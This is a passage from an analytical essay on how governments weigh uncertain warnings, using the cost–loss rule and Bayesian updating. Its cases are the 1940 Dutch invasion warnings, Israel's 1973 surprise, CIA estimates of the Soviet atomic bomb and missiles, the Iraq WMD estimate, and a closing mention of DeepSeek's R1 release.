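Towards noon on 9 May, Oster told Sas that the attack would start the next day. That evening Oster checked whether Hitler had postponed it again and found no counter-order. Sas telephoned the duty officer in The Hague on an open line and told him to expect the attack at daybreak. An intelligence officer rang back to check the message, and German wiretappers listened in on the call. The Germans attacked at dawn. RealClearHistory's *End of Phoney War and Fall of France* (2017) adds that the Dutch and Belgian governments did not share the news with Britain or France. It also credits Oster with sending the exact date on 3 May, but the German orders left the date open until the 9th, so any date he sent earlier can only have been provisional.

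The last warning deserved more attention than the first, even from someone who had largely stopped trusting the source. The reason is that an honest source is far more reliable a few hours before an attack than five days before it. Suppose that 20% of an honest source's dates hold when he gives them five days ahead, and 95% when he gives them on the last evening, after checking for a counter-order:

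| Warning | Chance that the source is honest | Chance that an honest source's date holds | Chance of an attack on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First date, five days ahead | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| After ten misses, five days ahead | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| After ten misses, on the last evening | 30% | 95% | 29% |

An officer who kept a single score for the source and lowered it after every miss would overlook this. To notice it, he would have had to ask Sas how his informant knew and what could still stop the attack. But when General Winkelman, who had replaced Reynders as commander-in-chief, heard over lunch about a senior German officer who opposed Hitler, he said he did not know the man but found him despicable. Even if the German was despicable, that had little bearing on whether his dates were right.

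The Dutch cancelled leave and flooded land in November, so Tigchelaar overstates the case in writing that they ignored all these warnings. *1940 plans and preparations* reports that the changing dates kept causing occasional alerts after that. Leiden University's *Wouter Linmans* (2021) describes a dissertation that disputes the idea of an unsuspecting country. Linmans found that from 1935 all the major Dutch parties wanted to invest in the military, and he thinks that earlier historians relied too much on hindsight.

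It is also uncertain how much the Dutch could have gained by believing Sas. In 1935 the director of their staff college had concluded that the country could not withstand even a limited German attack. But cheap measures were available. The college recommended permanently guarding the bridges over the great rivers and fitting the most important ones in the east with explosives in peacetime. The high command agreed, but Tigchelaar says too little came of it.

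### The cost–loss rule

How sure must a government be before it acts? The simplest answer compares two costs. Call the cost of a precaution C, the loss it would avoid if the harm comes L, and the probability of the harm p. Acting costs C whatever happens, and not acting costs p × L on average. The government should therefore act when:

p > C / L

By this rule, the deputy minister needed to be 34% sure of an attack before buying valves for every water utility, but only 8% sure before buying them for the four largest. She was 31% sure, so she was right to buy only the four sets. The required probability rises with the price of the precaution. If valves for every utility had cost 600 million instead of 340 million, she would have been right to wait until she was 60% sure, and by then it might have been too late to install them.

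The rule also implies that a sensible government will raise many false alarms. If its threshold is 10%, it should act on a warning that has a 10% chance of being right, and nine out of ten such warnings will be wrong. A run of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

Suppose the Dutch would cancel leave and flood fields if they saw at least a 10% chance of invasion on a given date, and that each warning came five days before the date it named. A command that allowed for postponements would put the first date at 16%. Its trust in the source would fall slowly, so it would act on the first seven dates and ignore the eighth. A command that expected an honest source's dates to hold 80% of the time would put the first date at 64%, the second at 36%, the third at 11% and the fourth at about 2%. It would be much too alarmed at first and would ignore the warnings after three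 misses.

The students in Burgeno and Joslyn's snow experiments did not lose trust this fast after a wrong forecast, but they had no reason to suspect that the forecaster worked for an enemy. Whether an official acts on a warning also depends on the cost of precautions. Officials may decline to act on a warning from a source they still trust because the last precaution was too expensive, or act despite having lost trust because the next one is cheap.

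The rule depends on good estimates of C and L, which can include more than money. The Dutch foreign minister forbade any joint preparation with Britain, France or Belgium so that Hitler would have no excuse to call the Netherlands less than neutral. If a precaution might provoke an attack, that risk is part of C and raises the probability of attack needed to justify the precaution. A precaution that deters the attacker lowers that threshold, but it also makes it hard for the government to learn whether the warning was true, as Israel found in 1973.

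### Israel's alert in the spring of 1973

Israel took the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in the June 1967 war. It guarded both with a small regular army and relied on calling up reserves if war came. Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War*, notes that Israel had one division in Sinai against an Egyptian invasion force of five, and that the reserves would have to travel more than 250 kilometres to reach the Suez Canal. Israel therefore needed enough notice of an attack to bring them forward, and the army's plans assumed that military intelligence would provide it.

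Israeli military intelligence judged the danger of war by what Israelis came to call the Concept. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the war, defined the Concept as two assumptions. The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and in particular to paralyse the Israeli air force by hitting its main airfields. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. According to Oren, the Concept was based on Egyptian documents and discussions that Israel knew about from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser.

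The first alarm came in late 1972. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes reports that President Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Golda Meir, the prime minister, met her advisers on 1 December, and Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, said he expected local shooting along the canal in early 1973. No war had begun by the end of 1972.

More warnings arrived in the spring, some of them from Marwan. On 24 April Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, told ministers of reports that Egypt and Syria might start a war within the next month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*. But *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War* (Shalom, 2024) quotes him as telling the same meeting that the likelihood of Egypt opening fire in May was "very small". Dayan and David Elazar,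 the army's chief of staff, nevertheless moved to prepare the army for war. May passed without an attack.

On the usual account, the quiet May made Zeira look right and the chief of staff look needlessly anxious. But it should have strengthened the Concept only slightly. Suppose a minister was 70% confident in the Concept. A quiet May was certain if the Concept was correct, but it might still have been 85% likely if the Concept was wrong, because Egypt could have chosen another month to attack. The minister's confidence should then have risen to about 73%.

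Even this small rise assumes that Israel's alert had no effect on Egypt. Oren argues that Sadat needed surprise, and that if Israel noticed his preparations and mobilised, he could call off the attack, mock the Israelis for panicking and wait for another opportunity. If Oren is right, a quiet May was certain whether or not the Concept was correct, and the minister should have stayed at 70%.

### False alarm or postponed attack?

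Historians still disagree about why no war came in May. The usual account in Israel and the West is that Egypt and Syria were about to attack and that Israel deterred them, partly by calling up some of its reserves. Henry Kissinger also claimed some credit, saying he had got the Soviet Union to make Sadat wait until after a June summit with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. *We Will be Two Ismails*, which calls the Israeli alert costly, rejects this, arguing that Egypt and Syria had already settled on October for their joint offensive.

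*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) goes further and disputes that there was much of an alarm. It argues from the minutes of government and general staff meetings that neither the government nor the army thought war was imminent. On this account, that spring's measures were long-term preparations, and the army had called up reserves for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem.

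The minutes are better evidence of what Israelis believed at the time than memoirs by people with reputations to defend, and Zeira's assessment of 24 April is consistent with the minutes. But the minutes cannot show what Sadat intended, and for that the article relies on memoirs by Egyptians, who also had reputations to defend.

The answer affects what Israel should have learned:

| Why no war came in May | What it implied for the autumn |
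|---|---|
| Egypt had no intention of fighting | The warnings were wrong, and the danger was small |
| The Israeli alert deterred Egypt | The danger would return when Israel relaxed |
| The Soviet Union persuaded Egypt to wait | The danger would return after the June summit |
| Egypt had already chosen October | The warnings were right about the war but wrong about the date |

Only the first explanation justified relaxing, and a quiet May was weak evidence for it. The same article reports that fighter aircraft arrived in Egypt from Libya and Iraq in April, which met the Concept's condition that Egypt must be able to strike inside Israel before going to war. Israeli leaders noticed and shared their analysis with the White House and the CIA, and the government directed the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. Oren thinks the Libyan aircraft were too few to matter, and that the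 Concept failed mainly because Israel did not keep it up to date. The Concept did not account for the Soviet Scud missiles that had been in Egypt since early summer, or for the possibility that a desperate Sadat would attack before he had the weapons he wanted.

If the government did give this directive, Israel's leaders drew the right conclusion and later failed to act on it, so the spring alarm did not simply make them complacent.

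A forecast that covers a period of time is harder to dismiss after a quiet month than one that names a date. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown*, Roger Merrick, an analyst at the US State Department, wrote in May 1973 that without a credible American peace initiative, the chance of war between Egypt and Israel within six months was better than even. War began about five months later. His memo is well known partly because it turned out right, so it is weak evidence of how good such forecasts usually were. But the six-month window was sound, since nobody could dismiss the forecast at the end of May, and a reader in September would have known that it still had two months to run.

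### October and the Agranat Commission

By the start of October, Egyptian and Syrian forces had massed along the front lines. Israeli military intelligence attributed this to a defensive deployment in Syria and an exercise in Egypt, which had held similar exercises before. An exercise and a real attack look much alike until the last moment, so the presence of troops alone could not distinguish them. But according to the Agranat Commission, the size of these forces and the way they faced the front were unprecedented. This kind of evidence could have distinguished an attack from another exercise.

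On 5 October the official estimate of the probability of war was still "low", or even "lower than low". By then five of the six senior analysts covering Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the ministers and commanders who received the estimate did not know this. They had no second opinion, because no other body in Israel produced intelligence estimates. Israel later tried to correct this weakness, partly with a devil's advocate unit.

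The Egyptians could not understand why Israel did nothing. A source quoted by the Israel State Archives reported that they thought the Israelis were either confident of destroying any attack or unaware of how serious the situation was.

Marwan gave the final warning to the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London on the night of 5 October. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*, the warning reached Israel at 4 a.m., ten hours before the attack. Zeira then reported that the war would start at 6 p.m., but it started at about 2 p.m. Dayan and Elazar disagreed on how many reserves to call up, and Meir sided with Elazar. She said that if there really was going to be a war, Israel had to be "in the best position possible" (Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*). But Israel had no time to mobilise in an orderly way.

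In its interim report of April 1974, the Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. Zeira and his staff had clung to the Concept after it had become obsolete. Zeira had promised, without grounds, to give the army enough notice of an all-out attack to call up the reserves. His staff had explained away the many warnings they received in the last days before the war. The commission recommended removing Zeira, his chief of research and Elazar. It found that Dayan had behaved reasonably in following the advice of his generals, and it praised Meir's decision to mobilise.

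Several historians and commentators think this was too lenient on the politicians. Oren notes that the government limited the inquiry to the run-up to the war and its first three days, which excluded Meir's diplomacy. He adds that one of the five members had asked, hours before agreeing to serve, whether Meir would make him a minister. Kipnis (2023) argues that the war did not surprise Israel's leaders, and that they kept the reserves at home because of a political decision made long before. The commission's report slightly supports his argument, since it says Meir mobilised on 6 October despite "weighty political considerations". But it is hard to see why she would have waited until the last morning if she had expected the war all along.

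Shalom shows that the politicians shared the generals' confidence and had their own reasons for it. In a speech on 17 July 1973, Dayan argued that the United States and the Soviet Union did not want a war, and he said little about the military balance. Meir and Zeira also expected the Soviet Union to hold Egypt back. A more careful intelligence briefing in April had included the possibility that Egypt might fight even if the Soviet Union told it not to.

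Oren claims that the important mistake was about the result of a war, not its probability. Israel's leaders believed the regular army could stop an attack without the reserves. At a meeting in Meir's home on 18 April, Elazar said that Israel was not interested in war, but that if one came he favoured striking a heavy blow. Many of his colleagues thought another war would be regrettable but would bring the Arabs closer to accepting Israel's terms.

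The cost–loss rule shows how much this belief mattered. If the regular army can hold, being caught by surprise might be only three times as bad for Israel as mobilising, so the government should mobilise only if the probability of war is above 33%. If the army cannot hold, surprise might be fifty times as bad, and the threshold falls to 2%. These numbers are invented, but a "low" probability, say 5%, would justify keeping the reserves at home in the first case and calling them up in the second. The decision could therefore have been badly wrong even if Zeira's estimate was exactly right for what he knew.

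The commission judged Elazar in much the same way. It held that he should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the beginning of the week and a large one by the morning of 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) is more favourable, crediting him with a clear approach to managing risk. On 5 October he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line, which was cheap, but he did not mobilise the reserves, which would have been expensive. This would have been sensible if intelligence could give as much notice as it had promised, because waiting would then have done no harm.

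If Israel had mobilised whenever it saw at least a 2% chance of war, it could have justified up to 49 needless mobilisations for every real war. No country could keep that up for long, because each mobilisation takes reservists away from their jobs. An enemy who noticed could also hold an exercise every month until Israel stopped responding. The kind of partial call-up the commission recommended would have been easier to repeat.

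## Estimates kept against the evidence: Soviet weapons, Iraq and Chinese AI

Israeli intelligence held on to the Concept for months after events in Egypt had made it obsolete. American intelligence has kept some assumptions about foreign weapons for years. Between 1946 and 1949 its analysts overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb, and in 2002 they concluded that Iraq had weapons it did not have. Both times they received evidence against the assumption and interpreted it to fit.

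### How the date settled on mid-1953

After August 1945, officials in Washington wanted to know how long the United States would be the only country with an atomic bomb. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their answers, which ranged from two years to never. General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, and knew more about it than anyone. Within three months he told the War Department that a normal peacetime effort would take 7 to 10 years, told the House of Representatives 5 to 20, and told the Senate 15 to 20. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years in 1946. President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

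The official answer came from the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which drew on the work of the other intelligence agencies. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, follows its estimates up to the Soviet test of 29 August 1949:

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
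| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

As Steury observes, further analysis made the estimates more precise and less accurate. In 1946 the analysts called any such projection "at best educated guesswork". In 1948 they told Truman that they still could not determine the project's exact status, but they gave him a most probable date anyway.

Gordin found that many people outside the CIA who said in 1945 that a Soviet bomb was "five years" away were still saying so in 1947 and 1949. Building a bomb is a project with known stages, so a country that has worked on it for four years should be closer to finishing. Repeating the same forecast can be rational when an event is equally likely to happen in any year. The forecasters also seldom specified what they meant by having a bomb. It could mean knowing the physics, running a reactor, exploding a test device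 or owning a stockpile, and these could be years apart.

### The uranium assumption

American intelligence had no agents inside the Soviet Union, and Soviet physicists had stopped publishing on atomic energy during the war. Analysts therefore started with the supply of uranium, which they thought they could measure. Through a joint trust, the United States and Britain had secured 97% of the world's known uranium. Their richest ore was at least half uranium, while the Soviet Union had to use ore that was sometimes only 1–2% uranium. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium.

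The assumption was largely right about the difficulty, as Gordin lists the uranium shortage among the factors that most slowed the Soviet project. But the analysts wrongly treated prewar geological surveys as a limit on how much uranium the Soviets could mine later. By 1946 Soviet miners were working deposits in the Urals that the CIA did not know about, although it did know that a German mining expert was prospecting for the Soviets near Tashkent.

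Gordin noticed that people with the most access to secrets tended to give the longest estimates. Part of the explanation is that Groves knew about the secret Western monopoly on uranium and most of the physicists did not, which gave him another reason to expect a long delay. He also doubted that a country ruined by war could build an entire nuclear industry, and he did not allow for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice everything else for the bomb. The physicists came closer to the right date, but partly because they underestimated the industrial problems, so their success is limited evidence that they understood the Soviet project better than he did.

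The analysts combined the uranium assumption with a timetable from the Manhattan Project. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviet Union had at most a small pilot reactor, the stage the United States had reached in December 1942. The Americans tested their first bomb 31 months after that. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

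The same timetable gives a different date if it is counted from an earlier start. Gordin puts the whole American project at three and a half years. The CIA later dated the Soviet project from late 1945, and three and a half years from then is the spring of 1949. So the limit in the estimate depended on the belief that the Soviets had got no further than a pilot reactor by mid-1947, and that belief depended heavily on how much uranium the analysts thought the Soviets had.

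### Thirty tons of calcium a month

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, told the Americans in Berlin that his plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day, which was trucked away for shipment to the Soviet Union. Very pure calcium can separate uranium metal from its ore, and Lowenhaupt recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that his section of the Manhattan Project's intelligence staff had been waiting for such a lead.

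By mid-January the plant was shipping 30 tons of calcium a month, when the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. According to Steury, so much calcium of such purity had no non-nuclear use. More evidence arrived during 1947. Shipping papers showed three rail cars of calcium leaving in July for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where German specialists were producing uranium metal for the Soviets. The CIA tested samples and found the calcium suitable for making uranium metal. Wartime aerial photographs of the calcium plant were consistent with the engineer's production figures.

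That much calcium was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts acknowledged that this seemed to indicate two large reactors for making plutonium, the explosive material in one type of atomic bomb. But they argued that the Soviet Union could not be running such a project because it did not have enough ore. They estimated its total supply, mined and unmined, at about 2,700 tons, which a plant working at 60 tons a month would have used up in less than four years.

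The calcium order was evidence about how much ore the Soviets had, but the analysts dismissed it because of their existing ore estimate. Suppose an analyst initially thought there was a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the Soviets had enough uranium for large reactors. He might have put the chance that they would order this much calcium at 60% if they had the uranium, and at 5% if they didn't but perhaps hoped to find some later. The order would then be 12 times as likely if they had the uranium, so his odds should have risen twelvefold to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

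If he had been certain that the uranium did not exist, his odds would have started at zero, and multiplying them by twelve, or even a thousand, would have left them at zero. In the same way, when analysts never question an assumption, no evidence against it, however strong, changes their estimate.

Lowenhaupt attributes the analysts' strong trust in the surveys to hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, as scientists and engineers, preferred hard data to informants' reports, and that the CIA gave the subject too little attention. Of the roughly 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949, none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. A prewar survey of a closed country was arguably weaker evidence than a railway shipping list from the previous month, though the preference for hard data is understandable.

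### Better evidence and the same date

In July 1948 the analysts learned that their uranium figures had been too low. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to Truman, acknowledged this and raised its forecast of the Soviet stockpile. It estimated that the Soviet Union might have up to 20 bombs by 1955 if it completed the first in 1953, or up to 50 if it completed the first in 1950. It kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb.

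This can be defended, because the total amount of uranium limits how many bombs a country can make, whereas the first bomb needs only enough to run one reactor. But by the same reasoning, the shortage had never been a good reason to expect the first bomb so late. The analysts had one other reason for caution. They had heard that the Soviet leadership was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947, but this report was a year old by the time they passed it on.

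A year later the evidence was better still. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee (1949), which combined the CIA, the armed services, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, completed a new estimate on 1 July. R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote in a covering note that it was the first to rest on reliable intelligence instead of educated guesses. The committee put the Soviet stock of uranium oxide at between 1,325 and 2,150 tons, compared with an estimate of 514 tons in June 1947.

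The committee also knew that the Soviets had a large programme to make heavy water. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons, and either heavy water or very pure graphite works. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The committee had heard no rumours of suitable graphite, though Arneson wrote that a graphite reactor "cannot however be dismissed". But the head of the Soviet project had told Stalin in 1946 that they would use graphite because it was quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

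The most striking evidence was a chemical plant that the Soviets had apparently finished and that looked designed to extract plutonium from reactor fuel. A country that has built such a plant probably has plutonium to extract, or soon will. Arneson suggested instead that either the committee had misread the evidence or the Soviets had built the plant before they had any fuel to process, as the Americans had done during the war. The second explanation was reasonable, and the plant did persuade the committee to keep mid-1950 as the earliest date. But an analyst who explained both the calcium order and the plant as premature should have begun to question whether the estimated date was too late.

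In July 1948 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, two and a half years before the CIA's most probable date. Both forecasts were based mainly on the uranium shortage, and by 1949 the two allies were working out the figures for Soviet mining together, so their estimates were poor checks on each other. Still, the shortage could not have settled the date by itself, since the two services started from it and reached such different dates.

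### The memorandum of 20 September 1949

One part of the American government had prepared for the analysts to be wrong. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, gave the air force the job of detecting foreign nuclear tests (Burr, 2009). Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". An interim detection network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949.

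On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. This was the network's 112th alert, and earthquakes and other natural events had caused the previous 111. The staff investigated it anyway. After 111 false alarms a government would struggle to call up its reserves again, but checking this alert took only a few more flights and some laboratory work, so the cost–loss rule justified checking every time.

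On 9 September the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman a report on the abnormal radioactivity that listed an atomic explosion in Asia first among the possible causes, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. On 20 September a group of experts wrote to the head of the air force to support the finding that a bomb had exploded. They included the engineer Vannevar Bush and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the American bomb.

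That same day the CIA issued a memorandum on Soviet atomic warfare (published in CIA 1994) that gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union had already tested one three weeks earlier. On 23 September Truman announced that "within recent weeks an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R."

The memorandum is poor evidence that analysts refuse to change their minds, because news of the radioactive dust probably had not reached the analysts who wrote it, although their own director had known for eleven days. Burr writes that they were out of touch with scientific intelligence, and the detection programme was so secret that few people knew what it did. The calcium is much better evidence of stubbornness, because the analysts knew about it and argued it away.

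In October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee, "I don't think we were taken by surprise." He said the error was a few months. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the mid-1953 estimate. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), a 25 October revision of the September memorandum, compared the test with the mid-1950 date and left out mid-1953.

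The test came ten months before the CIA's earliest date and almost four years before its most probable date, mid-1953, which is the fairer measure of the forecast. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) says the test came at least five years earlier than intelligence had anticipated, but that overstates the error. Five years is the time from the 1948 memorandum to mid-1953, not from the test to mid-1953.

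Willard Machle, who was responsible for scientific intelligence at the CIA, was more candid. He complained to Hillenkoetter on 29 September of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", and traced it to estimates of the uranium supply that relied entirely on prewar geology. He had identified the faulty assumption within a week of Truman's announcement, but most of the evidence he needed had been in the files for two years.

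### What the war planners had assumed

According to Arneson's note, military planners used these estimates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected a Soviet bomb only in the middle or late 1950s, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), which summarises a book by Gordin. If so, the Joint Chiefs assumed an even longer nuclear monopoly than the CIA did.

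According to the same summary, only the air force got the date right. This is hard to reconcile with a paper that Burr found in air force intelligence files, which was dated six weeks before the test and gave the same conclusion as the CIA. Gordin also points out that the air force had a reason to favour an early date because it would deliver atomic bombs, while the navy had a reason to favour a late one because it feared for its relevance. An early forecast from the air force was therefore weak evidence even if it turned out to be correct.

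In May 1949 the *Harmon Report*, written by a committee of the Joint Chiefs, assessed what a planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. It concluded that the bomb would be a major element of Allied strength, but that using it would provoke the greatest retaliation the Soviets were capable of. Officials estimated that this retaliation would probably not include atomic bombs for another four years, but in fact it could have included them much sooner.

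The planners needed new figures at once. By 1 October, eight days after Truman's announcement, they had an extended version of the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949). In April 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would probably have about 100 bombs during 1953 and 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955, according to a document from the National Security Archive. Two years earlier, the CIA's highest estimate for 1955 had been 50. Also in April 1950, NSC 68, an interagency report, called for massive military spending, partly because of the Soviet bomb. According to Burr, the Soviet Union still had only a handful of usable weapons at the end of 1951.

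### Soviet missiles: too many, then too few

In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Langan Riekhof and Lin explain that this surprised Americans because a country they thought backward had done it first. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. American estimates of Soviet missile strength began to err on the high side. Many analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would build intercontinental missiles about as fast as its factories allowed. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this assumption by boasting about how many he had. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on warnings of a "missile gap" that would leave the United States behind.

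In June 1961 the national estimate still put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100. By September American satellites had photographed most of the places where launchers were likely to be, and analysts cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true figure was about four. The Soviets had found their first missile too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers and were waiting for a better one. The analysts had judged Soviet industrial capacity roughly correctly but misjudged what Soviet leaders would choose to do with it.

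This correction took only a few months, because photographs could show directly whether a site had missiles. An analyst could explain away the calcium by assuming it was for uranium the Soviets had yet to find. A photograph of a forest with no missiles in it was much harder to explain away, though some air force officers still believed the missiles were hidden elsewhere.

The new estimates were then too low. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared about fifty forecasts that American defence secretaries had published since 1962 with what the Soviet Union later built. In nearly every case the Soviets deployed more missiles or bombers than the middle of the forecast range, and usually more than the top of it. Wohlstetter argued from these figures that the Pentagon had underestimated Soviet forces year after year, though many people believed that it habitually exaggerated the Soviet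 threat and so drove an arms race.

His critics replied that he had begun his count just after the missile gap, which left out the largest overestimates, and that he counted launchers but ignored quality. In the same years American officials had expected Soviet missile defences and multiple warheads sooner than they appeared. These are fair objections to a general claim that Americans underestimated the Soviet Union, but they do not explain why so many forecasts of launcher numbers were too low. Fifty misses are weaker evidence than they look, because errors by the same forecasters about the same programme are not independent. Still, a forecaster who compared last year's figures with the outcome should have noticed the pattern and raised the next range.

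The order of the American errors suggests that analysts were partly correcting for their previous mistake each time. They expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, then expected too many missiles, then too few. Betts warned that fixing one kind of intelligence error tends to produce another, and Iraq is probably the most damaging example.

### Iraq: the same fault in the alarming direction

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than American intelligence analysts had believed. The analysts did not want to underestimate Saddam Hussein again. He had also used chemical weapons and lied to the inspectors for years. When the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, the analysts lost their best source of new information and kept their earlier judgement.

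In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgement, which they had prepared in about three weeks at the request of senators. The agencies concluded that Iraq "has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, they based this on Saddam's past use of such weapons, his history of deception and his repeated obstruction of inspectors. These were good reasons for suspicion, but they were poor evidence about what he had in 2002, because all three would also have been true of a dictator who had given up his weapons but wanted his neighbours to fear that he still had them.

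The estimate did include dissent. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Energy Department specialists thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for rockets, while the CIA thought they were for enriching uranium. Readers could see that the experts disagreed about the nuclear evidence, whereas Israeli ministers in 1973 could not see the disagreement among their own experts. But even the dissenters largely accepted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

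Inspectors returned in late November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections over the next three and a half months. They found some empty chemical warheads and missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. American officials mostly took the failure to find stocks or a nuclear programme as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them.

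Bayes' rule does not allow this to work both ways. If finding weapons would have raised an analyst's confidence that Iraq had them, then not finding them must lower it. How far it should fall depends on how likely they were to find weapons that existed. Suppose she was 90% sure before the inspections:

| Chance that inspectors would find existing weapons by March | Her confidence after they found none |
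|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 40% | 84% |
| 70% | 73% |
| 95% | 31% |

For small stocks of chemicals in a large country, one of the first two rows may be about right, so an honest analyst could still have been fairly confident in March. A nuclear programme needs large buildings, special equipment and a lot of electricity, so the last row fits it better. The inspections should have changed the nuclear judgement much more than the others. The starting figure of 90% also deserved attention, since it came mostly from the early 1990s.

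The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. American forces found no such programme. In March 2005 a presidential commission led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman reported that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found that analysts had started by assuming that Iraq still had them, and had come to demand proof that it did not. They accepted information that fitted this assumption and explained away the rest. They had also trusted an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who invented his account of mobile biological laboratories.

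The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but its mandate did not cover how officials used the intelligence. Many critics think the Bush administration had decided on war before the estimate existed. If so, Iraq is a weaker example of officials heeding a mistaken warning, because they would have gone to war even if the estimate had been more cautious. Still, the estimate helped the administration defend the war in Congress and abroad, which would have been harder with a more accurate one.

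### The one percent doctrine

Iraq is the strongest case against heeding every warning. The war killed thousands of Americans and far more Iraqis, and the danger it was meant to remove did not exist. People who study ignored warnings tend to compare the burden of acting with the damage a disaster would do, but in Iraq the action itself was a disaster.

The journalist Ron Suskind reported in 2006 that Vice President Dick Cheney had set a rule in November 2001. If there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if this were certain. Suskind called this the one percent doctrine and argued that it shaped the administration's policy far beyond that case.

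The doctrine is partly sound. Under the cost–loss rule, a 1% chance justifies any precaution that costs less than a hundredth of the loss it would avert. For a nuclear explosion in a city, that covers a great deal of police work, diplomacy and border security. The error is in treating 1% as 100%, which makes any precaution that costs less than the disaster look worthwhile.

If the deputy minister thinks the attack, which would cost 1 billion, has a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss is 10 million. That is less than the 40 million that valves for even the four largest utilities would cost. If she treats the attack as certain, she should buy valves for every utility, at a cost of 340 million. But if her government received a hundred unrelated warnings like this one, each with a 1% chance of being right, and treated them all as certain, it would spend 34 billion to prevent an expected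 loss of 1 billion.

A defender of the doctrine could answer that some losses are too large to put a figure on. This helps to justify measures that are modest or easy to reverse, but a war can also cause losses that nobody can bound in advance. Continuing the inspections in Iraq was a much more modest measure that would also have reduced the danger. American officials argued that Iraq cooperated only because an army stood on its border, and that the army could not wait there indefinitely. That was a real drawback of waiting, but a small one compared with the damage of the war. The invasion ended the inspections, though each further month of them would have improved the evidence.

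The same distinction applies to warnings about AI. A small chance that a model could cause a catastrophe can justify testing it and monitoring its use, but a measure that would do great harm if the warning were wrong is justified only if that chance is much higher.

### DeepSeek and the estimate of China

In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that anyone could download. On tests of mathematics and programming it roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had first shown about four months earlier. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day. Langan Riekhof and Lin describe the release as a strategic shock to American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not build rivals to the world's best AI "at scale".

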